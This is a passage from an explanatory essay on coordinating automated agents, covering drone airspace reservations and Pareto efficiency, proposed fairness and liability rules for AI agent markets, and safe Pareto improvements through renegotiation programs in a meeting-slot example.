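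The result therefore depends on who files first. Suppose two drones want the same corridor at 10:00, and a detour would delay drone 1 by one minute and drone 2 by six. The total delay is one minute if drone 2 files first and six if drone 1 does. Without payments, both results are Pareto-efficient, because any change would delay the drone that has the corridor. If drone 1 has the corridor, drone 2's owner could persuade drone 1's owner to give it up with a payment worth three minutes of delay. Both owners would be better off, but the trade is possible only if the rules allow them to exchange reservations for payment.

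Filing order can also produce a Pareto-inefficient outcome. Drone 1 may have two equally short routes and happen to reserve the one that drone 2 needs. Switching drone 1 to its other route would help drone 2 without making drone 1 worse off, but nothing in the basic procedure prompts its service to switch.

The procedure also gives companies a reason to reserve airspace before they know they will need it. Limiting how early they can file, or charging for unused reservations, would reduce this incentive. Somebody would have to set the limit or the charge, so the system would need an overseer even though it has no central planner.

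In July 2024, the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Zipline and Wing, to share airspace near Dallas using services of this kind. In August 2025, it proposed general rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, including certification for companies that provide planning services. Sharing plans separates only participating aircraft, so a drone still needs another way to avoid aircraft that have not filed a plan.

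### Proposed rules for agent markets

Drone operators mainly need to keep out of each other's way, while agents in a market compete for the same goods. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to spend at auctions of shared resources such as computing time. They take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, along with his *envy test* for the result. The test requires that no user prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

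A result can pass this test and still be far from the system optimum. Suppose two users each buy one hour of computing at the same price. User 1 needs both hours for a job worth 10 and can do nothing with one. User 2 gains 3 from each hour. Neither prefers the other's hour, so the result passes the test with a total benefit of 3. Giving both hours to user 1 would have produced 10. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that fairness can reduce total welfare.

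Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. Tomašev and colleagues note that a more capable agent may bid more effectively, much as the stronger model got better prices in Project Deal. People who have no agent or do not want one would need another way to have their preferences counted.

Other proposals concern identity and blame. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a digitally signed record of its completed deals, which a buyer's agent could check before trading. Users might have to prove that they are real and distinct people before they receive a budget, so that nobody can collect several. When agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law should treat the group as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. Victims would then not have to work out which agent was at fault. But a group of agents may own nothing, so the law would also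 have to specify which owners pay.

Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in US stock prices. A similar collapse among AI agents might do less damage outside their market if they traded in their own currency and regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money. Some exchange would have to be allowed, because a market cut off from the rest of the economy would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials first, for example in managing a university campus's power grid.

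### Commitments that need no governor

Agents with no common authority over them may still be able to limit the damage when their demands conflict. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents act so that, whatever they would otherwise have done, none of them ends up worse off and in some cases at least one does better. For example, two countries that would go to war over territory could instead draw lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war. Each would be as likely to get the territory as before, and neither would suffer the losses of a war.

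*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when each agent would have its own reasons to adopt such a change. The agents in the paper act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants have to pick the same time slot for a meeting.

| Choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
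| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent may insist on its favourite slot because it expects the other to give in to a firm demand. If both insist, there is no meeting and both get 0.

A *renegotiation program* checks whether the other program also renegotiates and works out what the two would do by default. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Here, both could specify slot 3 as the replacement for a clash. An agent does not have to soften its original demand to do this, so if agent 2 would have given in anyway, agent 1 still gets slot 1.

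The agents might name different improvements, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they can still secure a minimum without agreeing on an improvement in advance. This minimum, called the *Pareto meet minimum*, consists of the lowest payoff each agent gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. Only slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and each agent's lowest payoff across them is 1, so the minimum is (1, 1).

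Agent 1 can safely accept this as a fallback because it gives agent 2 no reason to bargain harder. Agent 2 gets 1 from the fallback, the same as it would get by accepting slot 1. If agent 1 were also willing to fall back on an outcome worth 2 to each agent, agent 2 would risk less by insisting on slot 2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well with a program that secures its part of the minimum as with one that does not. If both agents use such programs, they are guaranteed payoffs of at least (1, 1), a total of 2, which is half the system optimum of 4. The guarantee cannot be raised in general, because agents with certain beliefs will fail to improve on the minimum.

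The option set affects this floor too. If the assistants could also pick a fourth slot, worth 4 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2, that slot would be Pareto-efficient because no other slot gives agent 1 as much. Agent 2's lowest payoff from an efficient slot would then be 0, so the guarantee would give it no more than failing to meet would.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agents know each other's payoffs.
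- They can read each other's code accurately and check whether it follows the renegotiation procedure.
- Each agent believes that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
- If renegotiating makes no difference to an agent's expected payoff, it prefers to renegotiate.

The assumption about punishment may not hold, because once agent 1 offers the fallback, agent 2 might gain by accepting fewer of the outcomes that are better for agent 1. Agent 1 could respond by offering the fallback only to programs that do not do this.

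The need to read code is probably the biggest practical obstacle. In an open environment, an agent may not know who owns the other agent, and reading a language model's code does not reveal how it will bargain. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed transactions automatically, could make some conditional commitments credible. The agents would commit to a short program that both can check, but they would still need a shared system to run it.
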